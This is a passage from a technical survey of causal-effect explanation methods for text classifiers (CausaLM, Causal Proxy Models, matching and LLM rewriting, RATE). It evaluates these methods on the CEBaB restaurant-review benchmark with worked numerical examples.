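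INLP's estimates were far too high. Feder and colleagues suggest this may be because INLP does not preserve the control concepts, which is plausible given how much correlated information it can remove. But the two methods also used different classifiers. CausaLM's classifier reads the vectors of all the words in a text, while the INLP estimate came from a logistic regression on a single summary vector, so their outputs would differ even if INLP had removed nothing. In the Balanced race experiment, where the true effect was 0.014 and the INLP estimate was 0.591, this difference could account for much of the error.

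The gender and race experiments were also an easy test of confounder control. In the Balanced version, the researchers drew the names at random, so a person's gender should reveal almost nothing about their race, and the control head had little confounding to prevent.

### Checks without counterfactual texts

Analysts rarely have counterfactuals, so Feder and colleagues also studied review topics, for which they could not produce any because nobody can delete a review's topic and leave the rest intact. They used a topic model, which groups words that often occur together, to find 50 topics in reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films. Without counterfactuals to compare against, they checked whether removing a topic from the language model had the largest effect on the kind of review most associated with it.

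In every version of the data, topics had larger estimated effects on reviews of related products. In the Aggressive version, the book topic had an estimated effect of 0.656 on book reviews and at most 0.181 on the others. The film topic had an effect of 0.605 on film reviews, 0.492 on DVD reviews and about 0.27 on reviews of electronics and kitchen appliances. The pattern makes sense, but it is little evidence that the sizes are right, because an explainer that doubled every effect would produce the same pattern.

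The researchers also trained classifiers on the retrained encoder's vectors to test whether it had lost the treated concept and kept the control concepts. Accuracy in predicting the treated concept was only slightly better than chance for gender and adjectives, but further above chance for race and topics. For the control concepts, accuracy was only 2 to 10 percentage points lower than with the original vectors.

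Low accuracy in predicting the treated concept is weak evidence that it was removed cleanly. Kumar and colleagues, who criticise adversarial training as well as INLP, proved that a classifier can do just as badly at predicting the concept from an encoder that still depends on it as from one that doesn't. The dependent encoder can also be better for the main task, so training may produce it instead.

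They found the same problem in their experiments. For the classifier that detects contradictions between sentences, adversarial training reduced the reliance on negation words but left it well above zero. For two tweet classifiers, it made no significant difference. When they applied adversarial training to a classifier that did not use the concept, the classifier began to use it.

These results do not fully apply to CausaLM. Kumar and colleagues trained the adversarial head and the task classifier together, whereas CausaLM finishes the adversarial training before training the new classifier. Feder and colleagues give this as a reason to expect less conflict between the two goals.

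Chance-level accuracy could even be a bad sign. In the 100 restaurant reviews, if the retrained encoder has lost information about the food but kept information about the service, a classifier should still predict the food concept correctly 80% of the time. If accuracy fell to 50%, the encoder would have lost the service information too. An analyst should therefore compare the classifier's accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the control concepts alone.

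### Debiasing as a by-product

A classifier that cannot detect a concept cannot learn a misleading correlation with it. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the Aggressive data and tested them on the Balanced data, where the correlation was absent. The table gives their accuracy with three encoders: the original BERT, a BERT given further ordinary training on the same texts, and a BERT retrained with CausaLM.

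| Concept | Original BERT | Ordinary further training | CausaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topics | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Ordinary further training slightly reduced accuracy in every case, so the improvement must come from the added heads. This result is useful for someone who wants a fairer classifier, but using the new classifier to explain the old one may mislead, because the new one has learned to make its decisions differently.

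### The new classifier is a different model

CausaLM shows what a newly trained model predicts without the concept, but an explainer should show what the original model would predict without it. The two models' predictions can differ even when the concept has been removed perfectly.

In the example of the 100 reviews, activations are 1 for good and −1 for bad, and the output is 0.5 + 0.25 × food + 0.15 × service. If the retrained encoder sets the food value to 0 and leaves service unchanged, the original classifier would give exactly the right answer, a change of −0.25 for a review with good food, but the new classifier has to predict the ratings from service alone. If the ratings match the original model's outputs, the new classifier predicts their averages, which are 0.80 for reviews with good service and 0.20 for the rest.

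| Review | Correct effect of removing food | Estimate with the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good food, good service | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Good food, bad service | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Bad food, good service | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Bad food, bad service | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The new classifier uses service as a substitute for the missing information about food. Its average estimate for the reviews with good food is −0.16, compared with the correct −0.25. If the encoder had removed both concepts, the average would have been −0.34. The control head preserved the right information, but confounding returns in step 3, with the error now in the opposite direction. Training the new classifier on a sample in which food and service are unrelated would fix this example, since the classifier would then predict 0.65 and 0.35. This requires labels for both concepts, which the analyst already needs for the two heads.

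Another error comes from random differences between the two models, because classifiers trained from different random starting points rarely give identical outputs. If the models' probabilities for each of two classes differ by 0.02 for this reason alone, TReATE will be 0.04 for a concept with no effect, because it adds absolute differences, which cannot cancel. This may explain why CausaLM overestimated most of the small effects.

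Feder and colleagues define a comparison that could measure this error by replacing CausaLM's encoder with the one that received only ordinary further training. Any difference from the original outputs then comes from retraining rather than from removing a concept. Their results tables do not include this comparison. Abraham and colleagues suspected that success on CEBaB depends on a close connection to the original model, which INLP keeps by leaving the encoder unchanged.

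### One model per concept, and only removal

CausaLM requires a separate retrained encoder and a new classifier for each treated concept. For CEBaB's four concepts, that is four additional copies of BERT, each with about 110 million parameters, for every model explained. Changing the control concept requires another training run. Abraham and colleagues did this with two consumer graphics cards, but the compute required grows with the size of the explained model.

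Like INLP, CausaLM can only remove a concept. This fits the adjective experiment, where the counterfactual texts contained no adjectives, but not the gender and race experiments, where the counterfactuals switched one value for another. In the restaurant example, removing good food changes the output by −0.25, while replacing it with bad food changes it by −0.50. All three of CausaLM's estimates for gender were higher than the full effect, although removal might be expected to give only about half of it. Feder and colleagues see this as an empirical success despite the mismatch. Another possibility is that differences from retraining compensated for the missing half.

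### CausaLM on CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues changed several parts of the method for their benchmark, where CausaLM explained BERT less accurately than the simple Approx baseline did.

| Setting | Original experiments | CEBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the adversarial head, λ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Passes through the data in step 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Control concepts | The most correlated one, and two in one test | The most correlated one |
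| Quantity estimated | Average absolute effect | Signed effect on each review |
| Changes tested | Removing adjectives, switching gender or race | All changes between positive, negative and unknown |

The lower λ could matter a great deal. In the earlier table of losses, removing the food while keeping the service lowers the total by 0.50 when λ is 1, but by only 0.05 when λ is 0.1. Information about food also helps BERT predict hidden words such as "delicious". If losing it raised the word-prediction loss by 0.10, removal would still lower the total with the original λ but would raise it with CEBaB's. Abraham and colleagues checked that INLP had hidden each concept from linear classifiers, but their description of CausaLM gives no corresponding figure, so the concept may have survived in the vectors. However, Feder and colleagues did not tune their settings either, so there is no evidence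 that 1 is the best value.

Controlling for only the most correlated concept follows the original method, but it leaves CEBaB's other two concepts unprotected. If service is the control for food, the adversarial head can still use ambiance and noise to predict the food label, so training can push the encoder to remove information about them too. CEBaB has labels for all four concepts, so adding two more control heads would have been easy.

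The test became harder when it moved from averages to single reviews, because individual errors can cancel out in an average. If two reviews each have a true effect of 0.25, estimates of 0.10 and 0.40 give the correct average, but each is wrong by 0.15. Under TReATE, an estimate with the right size but the wrong sign would also count as perfect. The errors that CEBaB measures may therefore have been present in the original experiments but hidden by the averages. The harder test is reasonable because explaining a single prediction requires the individual effect.

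The choice of changes is harder to defend. About 61% of CEBaB's edit pairs involve the value "unknown". If each pair is counted once in each direction, about 30% of the changes remove a concept, 30% add one and 39% switch between positive and negative. For the noise concept, only 15% of the changes are removals.

CausaLM cannot estimate the effect of adding a concept. A review that does not mention noise contains no noise information to remove, so the method should output zero whether the edit adds praise or a complaint. In practice, small differences from retraining will produce a vector that points in an arbitrary direction, with an average cosine distance of about 1. Even if CausaLM predicted the direction of every removal and switch perfectly, its average cosine distance across all changes would still be roughly 0.3. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the method can estimate only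 removals well, but their main scores combine all the changes.

CEBaB was therefore a fair test of whether CausaLM can explain any change to any review, which is what many users would want, but not of the original claim that the method can estimate the average effect of removing a concept. Testing that claim would require scoring removals separately, tuning λ on the development set and using all three available controls. It should also include the encoder with only ordinary further training, to show how much of the error comes simply from using a new model. Wu and colleagues also train a second network, but they give it the value the concept should take, so it can estimate the effects of additions and switches as well as removals.

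## Causal Proxy Models: training a copy to predict counterfactual outputs

Wu and colleagues collect pairs of texts that differ in one concept and run the explained model on both. They then train a second network, the Causal Proxy Model, to predict the explained model's output on the changed text from the original alone. CausaLM, by contrast, trains its second network without counterfactual texts. A Causal Proxy Model can estimate the effect of changing a concept in a review that nobody has rewritten. The change can be a switch from a rude waiter to a friendly one, which INLP and CausaLM cannot represent.

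### Where the pairs come from

The researchers tested two kinds of training pairs. The 19,684 human-written pairs use the crowdworkers' edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set. For the sampled pairs, the researchers matched each original review with another diner's review that had the same labels except for one concept. This gave 74,574 pairs from the 1,755 reviews in the exclusive set. Sampling requires concept labels for the training texts but doesn't require people to edit them.

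The proxy controls for confounders only as well as its training pairs do. A sampled partner has the same labels for the other three concepts, so learning from it resembles back-door adjustment. But the partner may differ in unlabelled properties, such as how expensive the restaurant is. A crowdworker's edit changes little of the text, so it usually keeps those properties fixed too.

### The factual loss and the input version

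Let f be the explained model, q the proxy, x the original text and x′ its partner with the target value. The proxy comes in two versions, which share a factual loss:

L(factual) = CE( f(x), q(x) )

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the proxy's probabilities match the explained model's. Wu and colleagues first soften both sets of probabilities, for example from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), so that unlikely classes count for more. Only the proxy's weights change during training.

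The input version has a new token, t, for each combination of a concept and a target value, which makes twelve for CEBaB. Its counterfactual loss is

L(input) = CE( f(x′), q(x; t) )

For example, the explained model might receive "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." The proxy receives the original sentence about the rude waiter, followed by the token for positive service, and has to produce the same output. The total loss is L(factual) + 3 × L(input). To explain a new review, the user appends the token and subtracts the explained model's output:

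Estimated effect = q(x; t) − f(x)

The user doesn't have to supply the current value, because the proxy can infer it from the text.

### The hidden-state version

The hidden-state version reserves part of the proxy's activations for each concept. In BERT, this is a slot of 192 numbers in the vector for the text's first position at layer 10. The vector has 768 numbers, so the four concepts fill it completely. To set the service to positive, the user takes these steps:

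1. Pick any training review with positive service. This is the source text, s.
2. Run the proxy on s and record the activations in the service slot.
3. Run the proxy on x, but replace its service slot with the recorded one before the remaining layers continue.
4. Subtract f(x) from the result.

The counterfactual loss applies the same swap during training:

L(hidden) = CE( f(x′), q(x with the concept's slot taken from s) )

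Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced this procedure, called interchange intervention training, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They used it to make a network's internal variables behave like those of a chosen causal model, and proved that if the loss reaches zero, every swap in the network has the same result as the corresponding swap in the causal model.

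Correct outputs alone do not guarantee this. In the example of the 100 reviews, the output is 0.5 + 0.25 × food + 0.15 × service, where good is 1 and bad is −1. Suppose the service slot stores service + 0.5 × food, and the last layer compensates by giving the food slot a weight of 0.175. Every ordinary output is still correct. But replacing the service slot of a review with good food and bad service with that of a review with bad food and good service raises the output from 0.60 to 0.75, instead of 0.90. The estimated effect of service is then 0.15, half the true value. The factual loss does not penalise this error, but L(hidden) does. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example of a tiny network that computes "A and B". Its output was correct for all four possible inputs but wrong for 6 of 32 swaps, and a single training step fixed all six.

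Wu and colleagues also train a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its slot. The total loss weights L(hidden) by 3 and the factual and classifier losses by 1 each.

The slots separate the concepts fairly well. The researchers took a review that complained about loud music and tasteless decorations but praised the friendly waiters and delicious pasta, and traced which words influenced the prediction through each slot. Through the noise slot, "loud" counted most strongly against a positive rating. Through the service slot, "friendly" and "waiter" counted in favour, but so did "delicious", which suggests that this slot also contained some information about food.

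In another test, Wu and colleagues set the food concept to unknown in the test reviews. This weakened the correlation between the food labels and the predicted sentiment by 57.5%, but also changed the correlations for other concepts. They treat these changes as a side effect to reduce, but even a perfect method would cause some. Removing only the food concept from the 100 reviews would raise service's correlation with the output from 0.83 to 1. It would lower food's correlation only from 0.94 to 0.60, because food is still correlated with service.

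### Attributes of the two versions

The next table describes both versions by the five attributes from CEBaB.

| Version | Complexity of the explainer | Access to the explained model | Concept labels needed at test time | Counterfactual representation | Confounder control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Same as the explained model | Weights | c′ | No | Depends on the training pairs |
| Hidden-state | Same as the explained model | Weights | c′, and a source text that has it | Yes | Depends on the training pairs |

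These attributes leave out the most demanding requirement, which is the counterfactual pairs needed for training.

The losses use only the explained model's outputs, but the method needs access to the weights because the proxy starts as a copy of that model. When Wu and colleagues started the hidden-state version from random weights, it barely learned to predict ratings, and its estimates were poor. Someone without access to the weights could start from an ordinary pretrained model, which should work better than random weights, though a copy may still have an advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to predict whether replacing some of a model's activations would change its output, and found that Qwen3-8B was the best at explaining Qwen3-8B.

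### Results on CEBaB

The table shows the errors for BERT with five star ratings. The first row combines the best earlier result for each measure, so the three numbers come from different methods.

| Explainer | Counterfactual training data | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | None | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
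| S-Learner | Sampled | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| S-Learner | Human-written | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, input version | Sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, hidden-state version | Sampled | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Proxy, input version | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, hidden-state version | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The results were similar for the other three explained models (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network). The proxies beat the best earlier result on every measure except one, where they tied. For BERT, having GPT-3 rewrite the review at test time also gave an L2 distance of 0.45 when GPT-3's prompt included human-written examples, but the distance was higher, at 0.71, with sampled ones.

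The results with sampled pairs are the fairer comparison with the 2022 methods, which did not learn from edits. The human-written training pairs come from the same editing project as the test pairs, so a proxy can also learn the crowdworkers' editing habits. Even the sampled setting used some edits, because Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring cosine distance on the development set. They also chose the hidden-state version's layer and slot size using test-set results, which probably makes its scores slightly too good.

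The cosine distances exaggerate how well the proxies predict the direction of an effect. Using a random training review in place of the counterfactual gave a cosine distance of 0.53, better than any earlier method. Almost any other output gives the class the model currently favours a lower probability than f(x) does, and a real edit often lowers that probability too. The random review's L2 distance was 0.84, so L2 distance separates the methods more clearly.

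### Training signal or more data

Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' advantage most likely comes from training on counterfactual outputs rather than from having extra data. Their evidence is that the S-Learner, a regression on concept labels, hardly improved when given the same data.

However, the S-Learner is a weak test of this. The sampled pairs only recombine reviews already in its data. The human-written edits add about 10,000 texts, but the S-Learner represents each by four labels, and 1,755 reviews may already be enough to estimate its few coefficients. A model that takes the whole text as input could benefit more from extra data.

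An experiment with the proxy itself gives better evidence. The researchers removed one or more parts of the method and trained the hidden-state version on the human-written data. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Hidden-state version | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.45 |
| Without the concept classifiers | 0.47 |
| Without L(hidden) | 0.79 |
| Original BERT with swapped slots, no further training | 0.80 |
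| Random starting weights | 0.81 |

Without the counterfactual loss, training on thousands of additional texts improved the L2 distance by only 0.01 over the original BERT. The extra texts therefore helped very little unless the network was trained to predict counterfactual outputs from them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a network that was never trained on swaps will probably handle them badly.

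The pairs alone are not enough either. One method averages the measured effects over all human-written pairs with the same target value and uses that average for every review, ignoring both the text and the concept's current value. It gave an L2 distance of 0.80. An accurate estimate seems to need both counterfactual outputs to learn from and an explainer that uses the text.

The quality of the pairs matters more than their number. Sampled pairs led to much larger errors than human-written ones, even though there were almost four times as many of them. This is probably because a sampled partner shares only its labels with the original. The proxy can therefore do no better than predict the average output for reviews with the desired labels, whether the original called the pasta "average" or "flavorless and rubbery". This is like using Approx with many substitute reviews instead of one, which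 would explain why the proxy improves on Approx's L2 distance of 0.81. A human edit keeps the rest of the wording, so the proxy can learn how the effect depends on that wording.

### Replacing the explained model with its proxy

Gat and colleagues accept that the method is effective but call the need to train a separate explainer for each model "a major disadvantage". A developer choosing between five classifiers would have to train five proxies and retrain them whenever the classifiers changed. By contrast, the same set of counterfactual texts works for any number of models.

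Wu and colleagues propose replacing the original model with the proxy, so that one network both makes the predictions and explains them. In most cases, this would lose little accuracy. BERT's macro-F1 on the rating task was 0.70, and its proxies scored between 0.67 and 0.70. GPT-2's proxies matched or slightly exceeded the original, but one LSTM proxy scored 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the original LSTM.

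To test how well a proxy explains itself, they replaced f with q in both the measured effect and the estimate.

| Version and training pairs | L2 distance when explaining BERT | L2 distance when explaining itself |
|---|---|---|
| Input, sampled | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state, sampled | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Input, human-written | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Hidden-state, human-written | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Self-explanation removes the errors caused by differences between two networks, which also affect CausaLM. With sampled pairs, however, the input version gained nothing from self-explanation for BERT or any of the other models, although the paper describes both versions as better at explaining themselves. An L2 distance of 0.38 is also a considerable error.

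Replacing the original model with the proxy is a reasonable solution for a company that controls its classifier and has suitable pairs. It doesn't help an outside auditor or a rejected job applicant, who need an explanation of the model that made the decision. Similar macro-F1 scores don't make the proxy equivalent to that model. Two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time could disagree on up to 60% of texts, although the factual loss makes that much disagreement unlikely between the proxy and the original.

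Later work applies similar training to language models that generate text. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trains a module that edits a model's activations so that the model's next-word probabilities match those it would give if the prompt were changed. The method resembles L(hidden), but adds a module to the model instead of training a separate copy.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained language models to predict whether a described edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The researchers got the correct answers by running the edited prompts, usually 30 times each in their main pipeline. The trained models also improved on prompts from a different source and on a test where the prompt contained a hint about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such predictions are not useful in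 themselves, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead. The same applies to a Causal Proxy Model whenever a good rewrite of the review is available, so its practical value depends on how difficult and expensive those rewrites are to obtain.

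## Substitute texts: matching and rewriting by a language model

Anyone who can obtain a good substitute for the text the diner would have written does not need to train a proxy. The user runs the explained model on the substitute x̃ and on the original x, then subtracts:

Estimated effect = f(x̃) − f(x)

CEBaB measures effects with the same subtraction, using a crowdworker's edit as the second text. Matching takes the second text, x̃, from a collection of existing texts, while rewriting has a language model produce it. Both methods need only the explained model's outputs, so they work on closed models. Toker and colleagues used only matching and rewriting to explain individual predictions by GPT-4o.

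### Matching on concept labels

Approx, the baseline from Abraham and colleagues, randomly picks a review whose labels match those the edited text should have. For example, to make the service positive in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter.", the match must be positive about food, service and ambiance and not mention noise. Gat and colleagues use "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." Classifiers predict the labels of the other three concepts, so nobody has to label the review being explained.

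Requiring the same food, ambiance and noise labels is a form of back-door adjustment that uses one comparison text instead of a group average. Among the 100 restaurant reviews, a review with good food and good service has an output of 0.9. Approx replaces it with a review that has bad food and good service, whose output is 0.4. The estimate is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, which is the correct effect. A random match only has to have bad food. Its average output is 0.16, so the estimate averages −0.74. For a review with good food and bad service, the random match gives −0.44 on average. Averaged over all 100 reviews, random matching estimates the effect of good food as 0.68, the same as CONEXP.

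In real reviews, a match can still differ in unlabelled properties, and sometimes Approx finds no match. Gat and colleagues used half of 1,463 reviews as candidates, an average of only nine for each of the 81 label combinations.

Propensity matching, a standard technique in medical statistics, matches subjects on their probability of receiving the treatment, given the confounders. If service is the only confounder of food in the 100 reviews, the probability of good food is 0.8 with good service and 0.2 with bad service, so matching on this score is the same as matching on service. Gat and colleagues instead calculated the score from the full text, which states whether the food was good, so the score is close to 1 for reviews that praise the food and close to 0 for those that criticise it. The closest match for a complaint about the food is therefore a review whose praise the classifier barely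 detects. This may be why propensity matching did worse than random matching in their tests.

### Matching on similar wording

Another approach uses a language model to convert every text into a vector, then picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that of the original text. The candidates need labels for the studied concept so that the user can search only among texts with the target value. They need no other labels, but the method doesn't explicitly hold the other concepts fixed. It relies on similar texts also describing similar food, ambiance and noise.

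Gat and colleagues tested three such encoders: RoBERTa, a sentence encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and the same sentence encoder after further training to predict star ratings. The third did worst, probably because it selects reviews with the same rating. The explained model gives such reviews similar outputs, which makes the estimated effect too small. For example, suppose a review has an output of 0.6 and the method needs a similar review in which the food is bad. Matching on similar outputs would choose reviews at 0.4 over those at 0.1, giving an estimate of −0.2 instead of −0.5. However, an encoder trained on the task label gave the best matches in LIBERTy, so this problem does not always dominate.

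### An encoder trained to find counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues also trained a sentence encoder specifically for matching. For each training review and each change, they collected four sets of texts.

| Set | Example for making the service positive | Desired rank |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | 1 |
| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | 2 |
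| Wrong counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | 3 |
| Invalid matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | 4 |

ChatGPT wrote the first and third sets. A wrong counterfactual is an edit of the original that changes a different concept, here by removing the mention of decor. The second and fourth sets are other diners' reviews, sorted by whether their remaining labels agree with the original's. Wrong counterfactuals rank above invalid matches because they share the original's style and much of its content.

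A contrastive loss teaches the encoder this order. For a text a that should be closer to the original x than another text b, it is

L(x, a, b) = −log [ exp(s(x, a)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, a)/τ) + exp(s(x, b)/τ) ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Gat and colleagues set τ to 0.1. At that value, the loss is 0.31 if the similarities are 0.9 for a and 0.8 for b, and 1.31 if they are the other way round. The full loss adds six such terms, one for each pair of sets. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each concept.

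Training requires labels for all the concepts, but these can come from a language model instead of people. The average L2 distance stayed at 0.65 with labels from ChatGPT. Matching a new review requires only the candidates' labels for the studied concept.

The texts from ChatGPT contributed little to these results. Leaving out both generated sets raised the L2 distance only from 0.65 to 0.66, probably because ordinary reviews contain few near-counterfactuals. The four sets mattered more when the candidates included wrong counterfactuals. The full encoder then had an L2 distance of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for one trained without wrong counterfactuals. When the candidates included the crowdworkers' own edits, the full encoder usually selected them, and its average error fell to 0.09. Users would not normally have those edits, but the result shows that the candidates limit the method more than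 the encoder does.

### Rewriting

To rewrite a review, the user prompts a language model to change one concept from c to c′ and keep the confounders as they are. The prompt replaces the label matching of Approx, and the original wording can also preserve properties that nobody labelled. Gat and colleagues compared three versions:

- Zero-shot rewriting gives ChatGPT only the instruction.
- Few-shot rewriting adds three human edits as examples. Three for each concept makes twelve in total.
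- Fine-tuned rewriting uses T5, a much smaller language model, trained on CEBaB's human edits.

The causal graph determines what the prompt should hold fixed. In one example, a patient reports a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the cough can cause the sore throat. To estimate the cough's direct effect, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste and pointed out that a cough could affect the throat. GPT-4 made the sore throat milder in one rewrite and left it largely unchanged in another.

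Both rewrites are plausible, but their average is unbiased only if they occur in the right proportions. If a weaker cough relieves the throat in 30% of patients but GPT-4 describes that relief in half of its rewrites, the estimate will include too much of the indirect effect. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the rewrites, which requires knowing the true proportion.

### Accuracy and speed

The next table gives the errors on CEBaB, averaged over three measures (cosine distance, L2 distance and norm difference), 24 interventions and five explained models. Three of the models were fine-tuned classifiers, and two were Llama 2 chat models that rated reviews without further training. With ten substitutes, the estimate is the average of ten differences.

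| Method | One substitute | Ten substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Few-shot ChatGPT | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Zero-shot ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Encoder trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa similarity | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Rating-encoder similarity | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

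Rewriting was far more accurate than matching. Like the Causal Proxy Models trained on human-written pairs, T5 probably benefited from learning the crowdworkers' editing habits.

Averaging ten substitutes improved every method, and matching improved the most. If the outputs of suitable matches vary around the right value with variance σ², the average of K independent matches has variance σ²/K. But averaging does not remove bias, and each additional match resembles the original less. When Gat and colleagues explained DistilBERT, the error of their trained encoder began to rise after about 20 matches, and with 100 it was no lower than with one.

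Matching is much faster than rewriting. In the 2023 measurements, explaining one review took 0.03 seconds with the trained encoder, 0.84 with T5 and about 2.5 with ChatGPT. For 100 reviews, the encoder took 0.27 seconds and ChatGPT took more than four minutes, about 900 times as long. This difference matters for live explanations but less for an audit of several models, because the auditor can generate the rewrites once and reuse them.

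Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about political topics, estimating how the writer's apparent age, gender and job affected an opinion classifier. Rewriting again had a lower average error than the trained encoder (0.39 against 0.59). But GPT-4 wrote the counterfactuals used as the correct answers, which may have favoured ChatGPT, a closely related model.

### Order-faithfulness

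Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard for explanations. An explainer S is order-faithful if, for any two concept changes,

E[S(change 1)] > E[S(change 2)] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

An explainer may get the sizes of the effects wrong as long as it ranks them correctly. It can halve every effect and still pass, but it fails if it ranks gender above experience for a hiring model that depends more on experience.

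CONEXP can fail this test. Suppose a model adds 0.5 for good food and 0.2 for good ambiance but ignores service. If ambiance is unrelated to the other concepts and service agrees with food in 80% of reviews, CONEXP gives service 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and ambiance 0.20. It therefore ranks service above ambiance, even though service has no effect on the model's prediction.

Their theorem has two parts. The first is that an explainer based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every causal graph. The proof assumes that the output on a substitute equals the output on the true counterfactual plus an error ε:

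f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

Averaging over all texts removes ε, so the average estimate equals CaCE and the order must be correct.

The second part concerns "non-causal" explainers, which the paper defines as any function of the texts, the outputs and the studied concept's labels. For each of them, Gat and colleagues construct a case in which it fails, by adding a hidden confounder. The restaurant example, where food has an effect of 0.5 and service 0.3, shows how this works. Suppose that food is bad exactly when the kitchen is understaffed. A new model adds 0.4 to the old output when the food is bad and subtracts 0.4 when the kitchen is understaffed. These terms cancel in every review that diners write, so the data look the same for both models. But improving the food without hiring more cooks removes only the added 0.4, which reduces the effect of food to 0.5 − 0.4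 = 0.1, below that of service. An explainer that sees identical data must give both models the same ranking, so it is wrong about one of them. (The printed proof has the signs of the two terms reversed, which would widen the gap between the effects. Swapping them fixes it.)

The theorem does not separate the methods cleanly. Matching on embeddings also uses only texts, outputs and the studied concept's labels, so it fits the paper's definition of a non-causal explainer. In the kitchen example, every match with good food comes from a fully staffed kitchen, and its output is 0.4 too high. The errors therefore do not average to zero, so the first part of the theorem does not apply. The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about ε.

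### Whether the errors average zero

The assumption requires the substitutes to produce the same average output as texts written after a real intervention. Random matching violates it whenever concepts are correlated. Approx satisfies it if the labels are correct and cover every confounder. Rewriting satisfies it if the language model changes exactly what the intervention would change, or if its mistakes cancel out.

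A biased method can still rank effects correctly. If the true effects are 0.5 and 0.3, their estimates stay in the right order as long as the two biases differ by less than 0.2. The assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary for order-faithfulness.

The CEBaB scores do not directly test whether the errors cancel, because they measure only how large the errors are. Averaging ten few-shot rewrites reduced the error only from 0.30 to 0.28, so most of it does not come from random variation between rewrites of the same review. The remaining errors could cancel across reviews or all be in the same direction.

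LIBERTy gives more reason to doubt rewriting. It uses an explicit causal model to determine what else should change along with the studied concept, and rewriting had a higher average error than Approx in that setting (0.55 versus 0.45). Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model can imitate a human edit without following the process that generated the data.

Even perfectly accurate average estimates would not validate the estimate for a single text. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can agree about the effects of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. A rejected applicant who wants an explanation therefore has to trust the individual rewrite.

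### Rewriting twice

The main objection to rewriting is that language models change more than the user asks for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers when training it. They had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it back. If GPT-4o had changed only the sentiment, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but the distribution shifted. The same check works for any model being explained and needs no human edits.

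GPT-4o often corrected typos. For example, one film review began "It wsa great to see smoe of" and scored −7.6. When asked to make the review start with a consonant instead of a vowel, GPT-4o also removed the typos. The rewrite scored −5.6, which makes an initial vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points.

RATE removes this error by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original value. For a text that has the attribute, with R as the reward model's score, the two estimates are

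Single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite without the attribute)

Double rewrite: R(rewrite with the attribute restored) − R(rewrite without the attribute)

The second rewrite of the film review started with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6. The double-rewrite estimate is therefore zero, which is correct. GPT-4o rewrote both texts in the comparison, so the corrections it usually makes cancel out.

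Reber and colleagues prove that the average estimate is unbiased under two assumptions:

- The unrequested changes come from the same distribution in both directions. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
- The score is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the unrequested changes and one that depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone.

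Under the second assumption, each score contains a separate term for the unrequested changes. Under the first, this term has the same average in both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it on average.

Two experiments tested the double rewrite where the true effect should be close to zero. The first added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As the number of typos increased, the plain difference in means and the single rewrite both showed an increasingly negative effect of the initial vowel, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. The second measured how length affected a sentiment classifier as the share of long reviews among the positive ones rose from 50% to 100%. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

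The correction also changed conclusions about real reward models. Plain comparisons gave much larger estimates of length's effect than RATE did, which suggests that part of these models' apparent preference for long answers comes from the data used to evaluate them. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

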